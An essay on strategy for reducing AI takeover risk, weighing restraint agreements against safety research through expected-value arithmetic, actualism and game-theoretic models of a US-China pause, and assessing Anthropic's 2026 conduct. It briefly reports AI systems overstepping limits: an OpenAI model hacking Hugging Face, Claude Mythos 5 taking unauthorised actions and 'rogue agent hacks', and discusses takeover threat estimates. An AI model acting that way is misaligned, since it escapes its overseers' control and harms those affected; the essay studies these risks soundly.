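Researchers and charities don't control which course governments take, so they have to decide how to divide their effort among several possible futures. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranges these futures by the amount of political will each one requires:

| Plan | Political will it assumes | What it provides for safety work |
|---|---|---|
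| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with slow and controlled progress |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team within a company cares, with little institutional support | Limited computing power for the team |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost nothing |

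Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. Kokotajlo's figure of roughly 15 per cent is higher than Greenblatt's 7 per cent, but it covers catastrophes of every kind. Plans C and D both prepare for a "handoff", when people let AIs manage the development of their successors. A handoff is safe only if the AIs are trustworthy.

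Greenblatt does not expect the better futures to happen. Greenblatt calls Plan A unlikely, and even Plan C assumes unusually responsible behaviour. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft strategy for a company in that position, with a lead of 1 to 12 months and managers willing to give up several months of it for safety. The draft predicts that something much less reasonable will happen in practice, and says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows its advice.

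Kokotajlo is somewhat more hopeful. In August 2026 Lawfare reported that he had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. He had also lowered his estimate for his version of Plan D, the default of racing as fast as possible, from 30 to 20 per cent.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. We can see why by writing the total risk as a sum:

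total risk = P(A) × risk under A + P(B) × risk under B + … + P(E) × risk under E

Suppose Plan A has a 20 per cent chance, the top of the AI Futures Project's range. If safety researchers could eliminate the 7 per cent risk under Plan A, the total risk would fall by 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 percentage points. Now suppose, with invented figures, that Plan D has a 30 per cent chance and a takeover risk of 50 per cent. Researchers who reduced that risk to 45 per cent would lower the total by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points. So a modest improvement in a more likely and more dangerous future can be worth more than eliminating the risk in a less likely one that is already fairly safe.

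This is a good reason not to spend much on making Plan A safer, but not to stop campaigning for it. Campaigners are trying to change how likely the plans are, and the low risk under Plan A makes it valuable to raise that plan's odds. With the same figures, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.01 × (50 − 7), or 0.43 points. A campaign that moved three and a half points would lower the risk as much as the researchers would.

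The comparison then depends on how much effort can change each number. Campaigners should find something else to work on if Plan A has a 5 per cent chance whatever they do, but if the chance is that low because hardly anyone has tried, they may be able to raise it with little effort. The forecast is 5 per cent in both cases, so a donor can't use it to decide whether to fund the campaign. Greenblatt's advice for Plan E depends on the same consideration, since it makes creating more political will the priority when almost nobody is making an effort.

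Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree less than their different priorities suggest. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names six authors for *AI 2040: Plan A*, including Greenblatt, who thinks that pushing for something like it is worthwhile. The AI Futures Project claims only that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for".

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives a further reason to prepare a plan that has little support now. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready when one comes shapes what follows. A detailed plan may therefore have to be finished years before anyone is likely to adopt it. If planners wait until the odds are good, the crisis may be over before they have worked out details such as how inspectors would count the chips.

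### Working on restraint and safety at once

Restraint and safety research compete when they need the same scarce resource, such as a donor's money or a researcher's year. A leading AI company faces a sharper conflict, because it must either stay in front, which gives it the best models to study and some influence over how the race ends, or stop and let its rivals pass. The strategy for Plan C discusses the second option, which it calls "self immolation". The company would put all its resources into safety, share the results with whoever took the lead, and show governments that it was serious about the danger. The strategy says that this may look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but that chief executives probably wouldn't agree to it.

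The two aims can also conflict within an agreement. A complete halt would give researchers time but might forbid them to study the more capable systems they most need to understand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects a decades-long halt to be hard to sustain. He therefore favours forms of restraint that allow research on actual AI systems and include standards for when development may continue. Someone who thinks such research is hopeless, or would speed up the race, has less reason to allow it.

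In other respects, safety research and an agreement to delay make each other more valuable. Suppose safety researchers reduce the risk by two percentage points a year, and would reduce it by three if their number doubled. In a race that ends after one year, the additional researchers lower the risk by one point. If an agreement gives them ten years, they lower it by ten. The agreement is also more valuable with the larger group, since nine more years of their work remove 27 points of risk instead of 18. Real progress would be less regular, but it would still depend largely on having both researchers and time.

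Some work helps with both. Under the Plan C strategy, the leading company would use its AIs to develop ways of checking compliance with international agreements, and to demonstrate risks that would make governments more willing to act. If this succeeded, Plan C could become Plan B or even Plan A. The strategy also lists weapons for destroying data centres, which might extend a country's lead. These weapons fit Plan B's hostile approach to China much better than Plan A's cooperative one, because a rival that saw them being built could reasonably doubt that the offer of an agreement was sincere.

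*We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends combining strategies that depend on different conditions, so that one can work when the others fail. An agreement depends mainly on governments, while methods for controlling misaligned AIs depend mainly on engineers, so one can fail without the other failing. Google's safety plan, which the post uses as an example, tries both to give models the right goals and to limit the harm they could do with the wrong ones. But both efforts could fail together if a race leaves the company too little time to do either properly.

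A government can prepare to pause while it is still racing, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". It could fund inspection technology, find out where the chips are, and discuss with other governments what evidence would make them all stop. If it never used these preparations, it would have lost some money and effort but would be in nearly the same position as if it had not made them. In the terms of the break-even rule, F is close to N, so a very small chance of needing the brakes and being able to use them would justify building them. That argument doesn't extend to actually stopping, because a failed attempt could leave the government much worse off.

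Carlsmith supports substantial effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want people working on AI safety to abandon technical research in favor of it. He is equally critical of people who admit that survival might require a long slowdown but won't consider one. He says their plan amounts to dying in the scenarios where we need restraint.

### Very small probabilities

A familiar objection to weighing odds against stakes is that large enough stakes seem to justify almost anything. If we multiply every benefit by its probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion trillion lives is worth a billion lives, so we should choose it over saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call such a verdict fanatical, and many think it shows that something is wrong with the multiplication.

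Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes that we ignore probabilities below some threshold. Monton's own threshold is about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set a much higher one, at one in ten thousand, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. People ordinarily ignore that risk, and Buffon thought they could ignore any smaller chance too.

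Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that we should accept the uncomfortable verdict that a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit can be better than a guaranteed smaller one. Making a benefit very slightly less likely but enormously larger seems to be an improvement. If we start with a guaranteed benefit and repeat this change often enough, we arrive at a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit. If every step is an improvement, the last option must be better than the first. To avoid that conclusion, we have to say either that at some step a minute reduction in probability outweighs any increase in the benefit, however large, or that a series of improvements can leave us with something no better than we started with.

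Whoever is right, a 5 per cent chance of a restraint agreement is far above the probabilities in dispute. It is 500 times Buffon's threshold and about 100 trillion times Monton's. People routinely insure their houses against fire, though the chance of one in a given year is less than 1 per cent. The people who run AI companies also treat probabilities of this size as important when they warn about catastrophe, and Amodei's range for the chance of catastrophe begins at 10 per cent. Anyone who thinks a 10 per cent chance of an agreement is too small to matter should, by the same standard, dismiss a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

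The break-even rule applies however large the catastrophe would be. R, F and N are all risks of the same catastrophe, so its size cancels out when we compare trying with not trying. With F at 52 per cent, the break-even chance is 5.4 per cent whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or end all future life. The size matters only when we weigh the reduction in risk against other costs, such as slower growth.

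Small probabilities may still be a problem for one person deciding whether to help. Suppose 10,000 campaigners working together would raise the chance of an agreement by one percentage point, and that an agreement would lower the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 15 per cent. Together they would reduce the risk by 0.35 percentage points. Each campaigner's average share is 0.000035 percentage points, or about one chance in three million of preventing the catastrophe. That chance is large enough to count under Monton's threshold but not under Buffon's.

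If they all followed Buffon and ignored their own share, nobody would campaign, and they would lose an improvement that none of them would have ignored had they decided together. We could avoid this by applying the threshold to what the whole group can do. But we would then have to say which group an individual belongs to, and someone who joins a campaign of ten people may not belong to a campaign of ten thousand. A government deciding whether to open talks doesn't face this difficulty, because its decision could change the chance of an agreement by several percentage points.

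## Whose unwillingness counts as a constraint

An AI company has more control over AI development than a lone campaigner but less than a government. It can stop its own training tomorrow, but not anyone else's. So when its chief executive says there is no alternative to racing, the claim may be true of the company alone but false of all the companies and governments acting together.

Suppose four trawlers are emptying a bay of fish. Each skipper can truthfully say that the stock would collapse even if that one boat stayed in port, but the four could save the fish by all staying in port. If a court asked them together why the fish had gone, they couldn't answer that others would have carried on, because no one else was fishing the bay.

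*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, similarly says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

A joint pause could still be hard to achieve. Stemplowska argues in *Feasibility: individual and collective* (2016) that some requirements on groups seem feasible but aren't. The skippers need a way to agree on a date and check that every boat is in port, and AI companies would need something similar. But we can't learn how feasible a joint pause is from the fact that one company can't bring it about.

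### Professor Procrastinate

The company's excuse depends on a prediction about what people will do. Philosophers disagree about when such predictions affect what we ought to do, and their standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) sets out the example in full.

Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a certain book, and receives an invitation to do it. The best outcome is that the professor accepts and writes the review. But if the professor accepted, they would keep putting the task off, and nobody would review the book. If they declined, the editor could ask someone less qualified. We can give the outcomes some invented values:

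| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

Actualists, as Jennie Louise defines them, value an option by what would actually happen if the agent chose it. Accepting is then worth 0, so the professor should decline. Possibilists value an option by the best that could happen. The professor could write the review, so accepting is worth 10 and the professor should accept.

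Both answers have drawbacks. The book gets no review if the professor follows the possibilist's advice, and the actualist's advice lets the professor escape a duty by being unreliable, much like the father in Brennan and Southwood's example who is too lazy to watch his daughter play hockey.

Although Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, they hold, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that the professor ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write. The professor can't do both, but if they did accept and write, accepting would not leave the book without a review, so they would have no duty to decline. The two duties are answers to different questions. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter explain that which options we should compare depends on what we want to know. We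 can therefore criticise the professor's bad habit even if declining was the best choice given that habit.

We are rarely certain what someone will do, so an actualist usually has to use probabilities. If the chance that the professor would write the review is q, accepting has an expected value of 10q, which exceeds 6 when q is above 60 per cent.

### Predicting rivals and predicting oneself

Suppose an AI company says that its rivals will build superintelligence whatever it does. We can reuse the illustrative risks of catastrophe from the break-even rule: 50 per cent if everyone races, 15 per cent if everyone pauses, and 52 per cent if this company pauses alone.

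An actualist compares the 52 per cent risk from pausing alone with the 50 per cent risk from racing, and concludes that the company should race. Possibilism also favours racing over pausing alone if the rivals really would carry on, even though the companies could all pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the debate as being about how an agent's own free actions bear on that agent's obligations. The company can't choose for its rivals, so a possibilist can also treat their refusal as fixed.

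The views lead to different advice when the company predicts its own refusal. Suppose the rivals would join a pause, but the company expects its investors to make it pull out after a year, and expects a broken pause to be worse than none. An actualist would advise it not to join, while a possibilist would tell it to join and stay in. On Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, the company ought not to join, but it also ought to join and stay in, and it fails in that second duty. Neither they nor the possibilist would accept the company's plea that it had no alternative. Lawford-Smith's formula likewise includes other people's motives among the constraints, but not the agent's own.

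In practice, a company often races both because its rivals won't stop and because it doesn't want to stop itself. We can separate these reasons by asking whether it would stop if all its rivals did. If it would, the obstacle is the rivals' refusal or the lack of a way to coordinate. If it wouldn't, it can't blame their refusal for its own racing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. Only the first depends on what others would do. The other two are reasons not to want a pause even if every rival had agreed to one.

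Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he seems to accept that Anthropic can stop, and "infeasible" must refer to stopping the whole field. His condition for stopping concerns evidence about safety and doesn't cover what Anthropic would do if its rivals offered to stop first.

Governments have fewer refusals to cite than companies do, because they can overrule some of them by law:

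| Who says there was no alternative | Refusals they can cite | Refusals they can't cite |
|---|---|---|
| One American AI company | Its rivals' and the governments' | Its own |
| The US government | China's | Its own and those of companies it could regulate |
| The US and Chinese governments together | Other states' | Their own and those of companies in both countries |

The necessity claim is therefore easiest for a single company to make, but even a company can use it only against a joint pause. It would still have to compare racing with the safer options it could take alone, such as developing its models more slowly.

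Correctly predicting that others would otherwise cause the same harm may not fully excuse causing it either. Suppose a factory owner poisons a river because the factory upstream would otherwise have done it. The people downstream are no worse off than they would have been, but many of us would say the owner has wronged them. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026, posting as So8res) asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you could do it more safely than the competition, and admits to having no confident answer.

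### When others do not do their part

A company that wants a joint pause has to find a route to it that allows for some people not doing their part. Lawford-Smith discusses a similar problem in *Cosmopolitan Global Justice* (2011). The philosopher Gillian Brock had argued that global justice is feasible because we can take clear steps towards it. Lawford-Smith replies that each step may be easy without the whole series being easy. If three steps each have a 0.8 chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only about 0.5.

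We can apply this to AI by supposing that Congress must pass a law, China must agree to match it, and the other countries with advanced chips must then join. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, and one success doesn't affect the next, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three succeed. If each success made the next step easier, so that the chances were 80, 90 and 95 per cent, the overall chance would be 68 per cent.

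Lawford-Smith also warns against treating early progress as evidence of eventual success, because the features that make the first steps feasible may be missing later. For example, carbon taxes have worked in some European countries, but perhaps only because the European Union has a governing body that the wider world lacks. Similarly, one company can slow down because one group of managers can decide to, but that is poor evidence that ten companies under several governments could do the same. Lawford-Smith suspects that many international agreements fail to bind in practice because nobody can hold states to their promises.

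It makes sense to begin with steps that are worth taking even if nobody else follows. A company that pays for research on inspection loses little if its rivals refuse to let inspectors in. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might start with domestic regulation and then try to extend it to other countries.

In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group has since proposed a bolder first step, which is to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the offer is serious. The plan does not assume that China will refuse. The next step would be to try very hard to negotiate a deal, and development would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened. It would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China.

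### Duties to change what is feasible

Even if an outcome isn't feasible now, we may have a duty to make it feasible later. Pablo Gilabert, who developed the tests of feasibility with Lawford-Smith, calls these dynamic duties. They require us to change our circumstances so that we, or others, can do what we can't do yet. For example, a country with hardly any doctors can't provide good medical care for everyone this year, but it can open a medical school and may have a duty to do so.

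Dynamic duties make particular sense if feasibility comes in degrees, because an agent can then do something useful even if success remains unlikely. In the earlier example, an agreement had a 10 per cent chance, partly because the United States had only a 40 per cent chance of trying. A company that raised the chance of the United States trying to 44 per cent would raise the chance of an agreement to 11 per cent.

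Such a duty applies only if the agent can improve the odds without unreasonable sacrifice. The leading AI companies are unusually well placed to help, because they have money and access to officials, and they know better than almost anyone what inspectors would need to look for. Soares argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". That is very demanding, but even a much weaker duty would require a lot of a company.

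The company's most direct option is to pledge that it will stop if certain named rivals stop, and to say what proof it would accept. If the rivals refuse, the pledge has no effect, so the company avoids the danger of pausing alone. If they do stop and can prove it, a company that mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe should want to stop too. A company that refused to make such a pledge on any terms would give us some reason to think that its own motives are part of the obstacle.

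If every company promises to stop only after the others have stopped, they will all wait for each other. They could avoid this by agreeing to all stop on the same date once every company on a set list has signed. The list has to include any company that could overtake the rest, but if it also includes minor developers, one of them could release everyone from the promise by refusing to sign.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and that its research institute would help build the systems for doing so credibly. Anthropic set out conditions for a joint pause without promising to join one, but those conditions could easily form the basis of a promise.

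OpenAI took a different position in a report published the same week, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. This is a reasonable view about who has the authority to impose a pause on everyone. A company that holds this view can still ask governments for a pause and promise in advance to comply.

Anthropic might answer that competing is its way of changing the circumstances. Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, talented people join because of it, and rivals copy it to avoid losing recruits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

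A leading company's example could well spread practices that attract staff or customers at a modest cost. It is less suited to spreading a pause, because a company that pauses for long gives up the lead that makes others want to copy it.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, complained that the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply from October and summarises his defence, which is that the change was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also attributes many of the decisions Calvin criticised to the Race to the Top, which he says is far more effective for a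 company at the frontier.

This argument is largely actualist, especially when combined with Anthropic's view that competitors would overtake a laboratory that paused alone. It rests on what rivals would do after a lone pause. That is a good reason not to promise to stop unconditionally, but a much weaker reason not to promise to stop if the others do, because then no competitors would be moving ahead.

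Anthropic slowed down even after it dropped the commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. However, according to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, no incident prompted the November delay of at least six weeks.

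These pauses suggest that Anthropic doesn't need a written commitment to stop for a while. But a commitment, unlike a series of separate pauses, can let others know in advance when Anthropic would stop. That would help a rival decide whether to slow down, or a government decide whether to propose a deal.

The November delay probably did little to slow AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay in training postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or roughly an hour or two per day of delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic was delaying one training run while the rest of its research continued.

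Amodei announced another measure at the same time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

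| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waits postpone superintelligence by more because they apply again with every new model. The delay is still only months, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

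If Anthropic used the six-week training delay to improve its security and the model's alignment, as it intended, the delay may have reduced the risk by more than the two or three days it added would on their own. The estimate measures the effect of a small step by a company that kept its research going, and a longer stop that included research would have a larger effect, so a defender of the race can't cite the estimate to show that acting alone is pointless.

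The criticism had peaked twelve days before Amodei announced the delay. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

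Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three more specific charges from the Center: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include Soares, who wants governments to shut down the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but presumably not that it should have stopped.

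An actualist can regard warning about a race while taking part in it as consistent, if staying out would make things worse. The charge about lobbying is more damaging. A strict law that applied to every American developer would remove much of the competitive pressure that Anthropic gives as its reason for not stopping alone. If the company helped to weaken such laws, it helped to preserve the constraint it cites, when a dynamic duty would require it to help loosen that constraint.

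Amodei's October reply to Calvin already addressed some of these complaints. He argues that Anthropic took many commercially costly steps for safety over the past year, and that these far outweigh Calvin's list. It played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It also put very strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models, delayed the release of Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He agrees that it could have handled some matters better, including a draft bill for Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

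The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop if its rivals did, since most items concern how it releases and sells its models, or whom it sells them to. Amodei's November essay is more relevant, because in it he asks for laws that would bind Anthropic along with its American competitors, and a company that lobbied hard for such laws would be doing much of what a dynamic duty requires. But Lifland objects that the essay rarely mentions international coordination, and no American law can remove the worry that China would carry on.

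## How likely an agreement to restrain AI is to be reached

No American law can bind Chinese companies, so the case for racing often depends on whether the two governments could agree to slow down together. The AI Futures Project gives something like *Plan A* a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe even under the plan, and that he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combining these estimates gives a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

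The 5 to 20 per cent estimate takes into account the chance that governments never try to reach an agreement. So do the forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, and from Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development (Metaculus, June 2026) | Before 2029 | 9% | 144 |
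| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (Metaculus, August 2025) | 2030 / 2035 | 16% / 25% | 22 |
| US and China sign such a treaty (Metaculus, August 2025) | 2030 / 2035 | 26% / 40% | 26 |
| International moratorium on frontier AI, with serious enforcement (Manifold) | End of 2033 | 23% | About 9 |

All but the first of these forecasts come from very small groups, and they cover different events. A treaty that only monitored AI would count in the second and third rows but not in the others. The probability in the third row may be higher than in the second because a government can sign a treaty that its legislature then refuses to ratify.

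The forecasts' different deadlines also explain some of the spread. A 9 per cent chance over the two and a half years from June 2026 is about 3.7 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the chance would reach 25 per cent by the end of 2033, close to Manifold's figure. But an agreement in 2033 may come too late. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks it about as likely as not that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. For someone who shares that view, the most relevant forecast is the 9 per cent one, which covers the period to the end of 2028.

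### When pausing is the best reply to a pause

People who expect no agreement often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Carlsmith argues that the AI race needn't be like this, because a country that builds superintelligence endangers itself as well as its rival.

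He imagines two countries, each of which thinks its own AI would be slightly safer than the other's. If your country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it is 10 per cent.

To see what each country should do, we can add some invented values. Let extinction be worth 0, a surviving world led by your country 1, and one led by the rival 0.4. A world in which neither rushed is worth 0.7, halfway between the two. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives your country's prospects:

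| | Rival pauses | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If its rival pauses, a country does better to pause too, because a 90 per cent chance of a world worth 0.7 is better than a 50 per cent chance of one worth 1. If its rival rushes, it does better to rush. The same is true for the rival, so the outcome is stable if both countries pause or if both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

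The result depends on how much each country fears the other's victory. If a country still values a shared world halfway between a world it leads and one its rival leads, rushing becomes the better reply to a pause only if it values the rival-led world at less than about 0.11, which is nearly as bad as extinction. Some politicians may see it that way, but that is a much stronger view than hating to lose.

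Carlsmith also describes a case in which pausing is best even if the rival rushes. Suppose both countries' systems get built, and each could cause extinction independently of the other. Humanity survives only if both turn out safe, which has a 20 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.4). Rushing alongside the rival is then worth 0.14, slightly less than the 0.16 from letting the rival rush alone.

### How pessimism can confirm itself

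In a stag hunt, your best choice depends on what you expect the other player to do. With the values in the table, your country should pause if it thinks the rival is more than about 57 per cent likely to pause. If each government thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to pause, both rush. If each puts the chance at 60 per cent, both pause. The risks and values are the same in both cases, and each time the outcome seems to justify the governments' expectations.

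Carlsmith therefore warns against assuming that a rival will defect, and thinks that credible signs of willingness make cooperation more likely. Optimism alone is not enough, because a country that pauses while its rival rushes gets the worst result in the table. But a government can make trust less dangerous. If inspectors would detect cheating early enough for the other side to catch up, and this raised the value of pausing alone from 0.16 to 0.28, a 28 per cent chance that the rival would pause would be enough to justify pausing.

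Even advocates of an agreement may be adding to the pessimism about reaching one. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo says that Richard Ngo thinks the AI Futures Project inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. Ngo would rather deny that it is a race, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo replies that the group talks about a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms, but he concedes that Ngo may be right.

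### Four strategic worlds

A more general model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing to make their AI as safe as possible. A state that races gains speed but runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Four variables determine what each should do:

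- the capability gap (Δ), or how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage (W), from 0 if the loser does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)
- technological uncertainty (σ), or how unsure it is that the more capable state will get there first

Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Depending on the variables, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

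| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both states race |

Carlsmith's example belongs to the Trust world. To find the boundaries, Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. If the rival is pausing, the condition is:

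C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which they set at 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both act alike. For two equal states, L is 0.5. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the threshold comes to about 1.6. In other words, a state should answer a pause with a pause if it thinks the drop from losing the race to catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as large as the drop from winning to losing. A second formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if the rival races. We can use the two to see what moves states between worlds:

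| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Unequal states (Δ = 0.2): the leader | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Unequal states (Δ = 0.2): the laggard | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

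*The last two rows keep W at 1 and σ at 0.1.*

Both states are more willing to pause if losing would hurt less, or if a sprint is less certain to decide the winner. When the cost C is 2, equal states are in the Trust world and could agree to pause. But if one pulls ahead by 0.2, the leader will pause and the laggard will race, whatever happens. This is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to build a large lead before negotiating. *Plan A* instead lets other countries catch up, although in this model equal states still race if they put C below 1.6.

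The results are sensitive to the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose as a middle figure. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave outcomes that bad at least a 10 per cent chance. The first threshold in the table rises from 1.6 to 2.9 if the risk is 5 per cent, and falls to about zero if it is 50 per cent, Carlsmith's figure. At 50 per cent, equal states should respond to a pause by pausing too, even if catastrophe were no worse than losing.

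The model also assumes that pausing removes the risk entirely. Kokotajlo estimates that the risk remaining under *Plan A* would be as high as the risk Roussel and colleagues assign to racing. If a pause removed only part of the risk, states would have less reason to choose it.

Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications in their model. The states move only once, whereas real governments could slow down a little and watch what the others do. The model also includes only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a moratorium harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, though they think the two powers could bring nearly every other country into an agreement.

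### Leaders who do not believe in the risk

Both models assume that each country is a single player that understands the danger. Carlsmith points out that a leader who thinks the risk is imaginary isn't playing either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. With no extinction risk, the values used earlier make rushing alone worth 1, and the outcome is worth 0.7 whether both countries rush or both pause. This leader would rush whatever the rival did, since an agreement would only delay AI's benefits. A worried rival could still offer something unrelated in return for restraint, such as lower tariffs, or apply pressure. Carlsmith notes that restraint doesn't have to be purely voluntary, but that threats between great powers could lead to war.

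Leaders also have rivals at home, and a president who faces an election in two years may refuse an agreement whose drawbacks come before the vote and whose benefits come after it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *Plan A* doubts that politicians connect AI with China at all. The commenter argues that the plan rests on the unstated assumption that by 2028 the country's leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's whole way of thinking, even though superintelligence still sounds absurd to most candidates.

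*Introducing Plan A* tries to explain how leaders might change their minds. In its scenario, several "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm, convince the American government that events are getting out of control. Such shocks are plausible, but they could also convince a government that it must get the technology first.

### Signs of political will in 2025 and 2026

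Roussel and colleagues think that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which in their model brings a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

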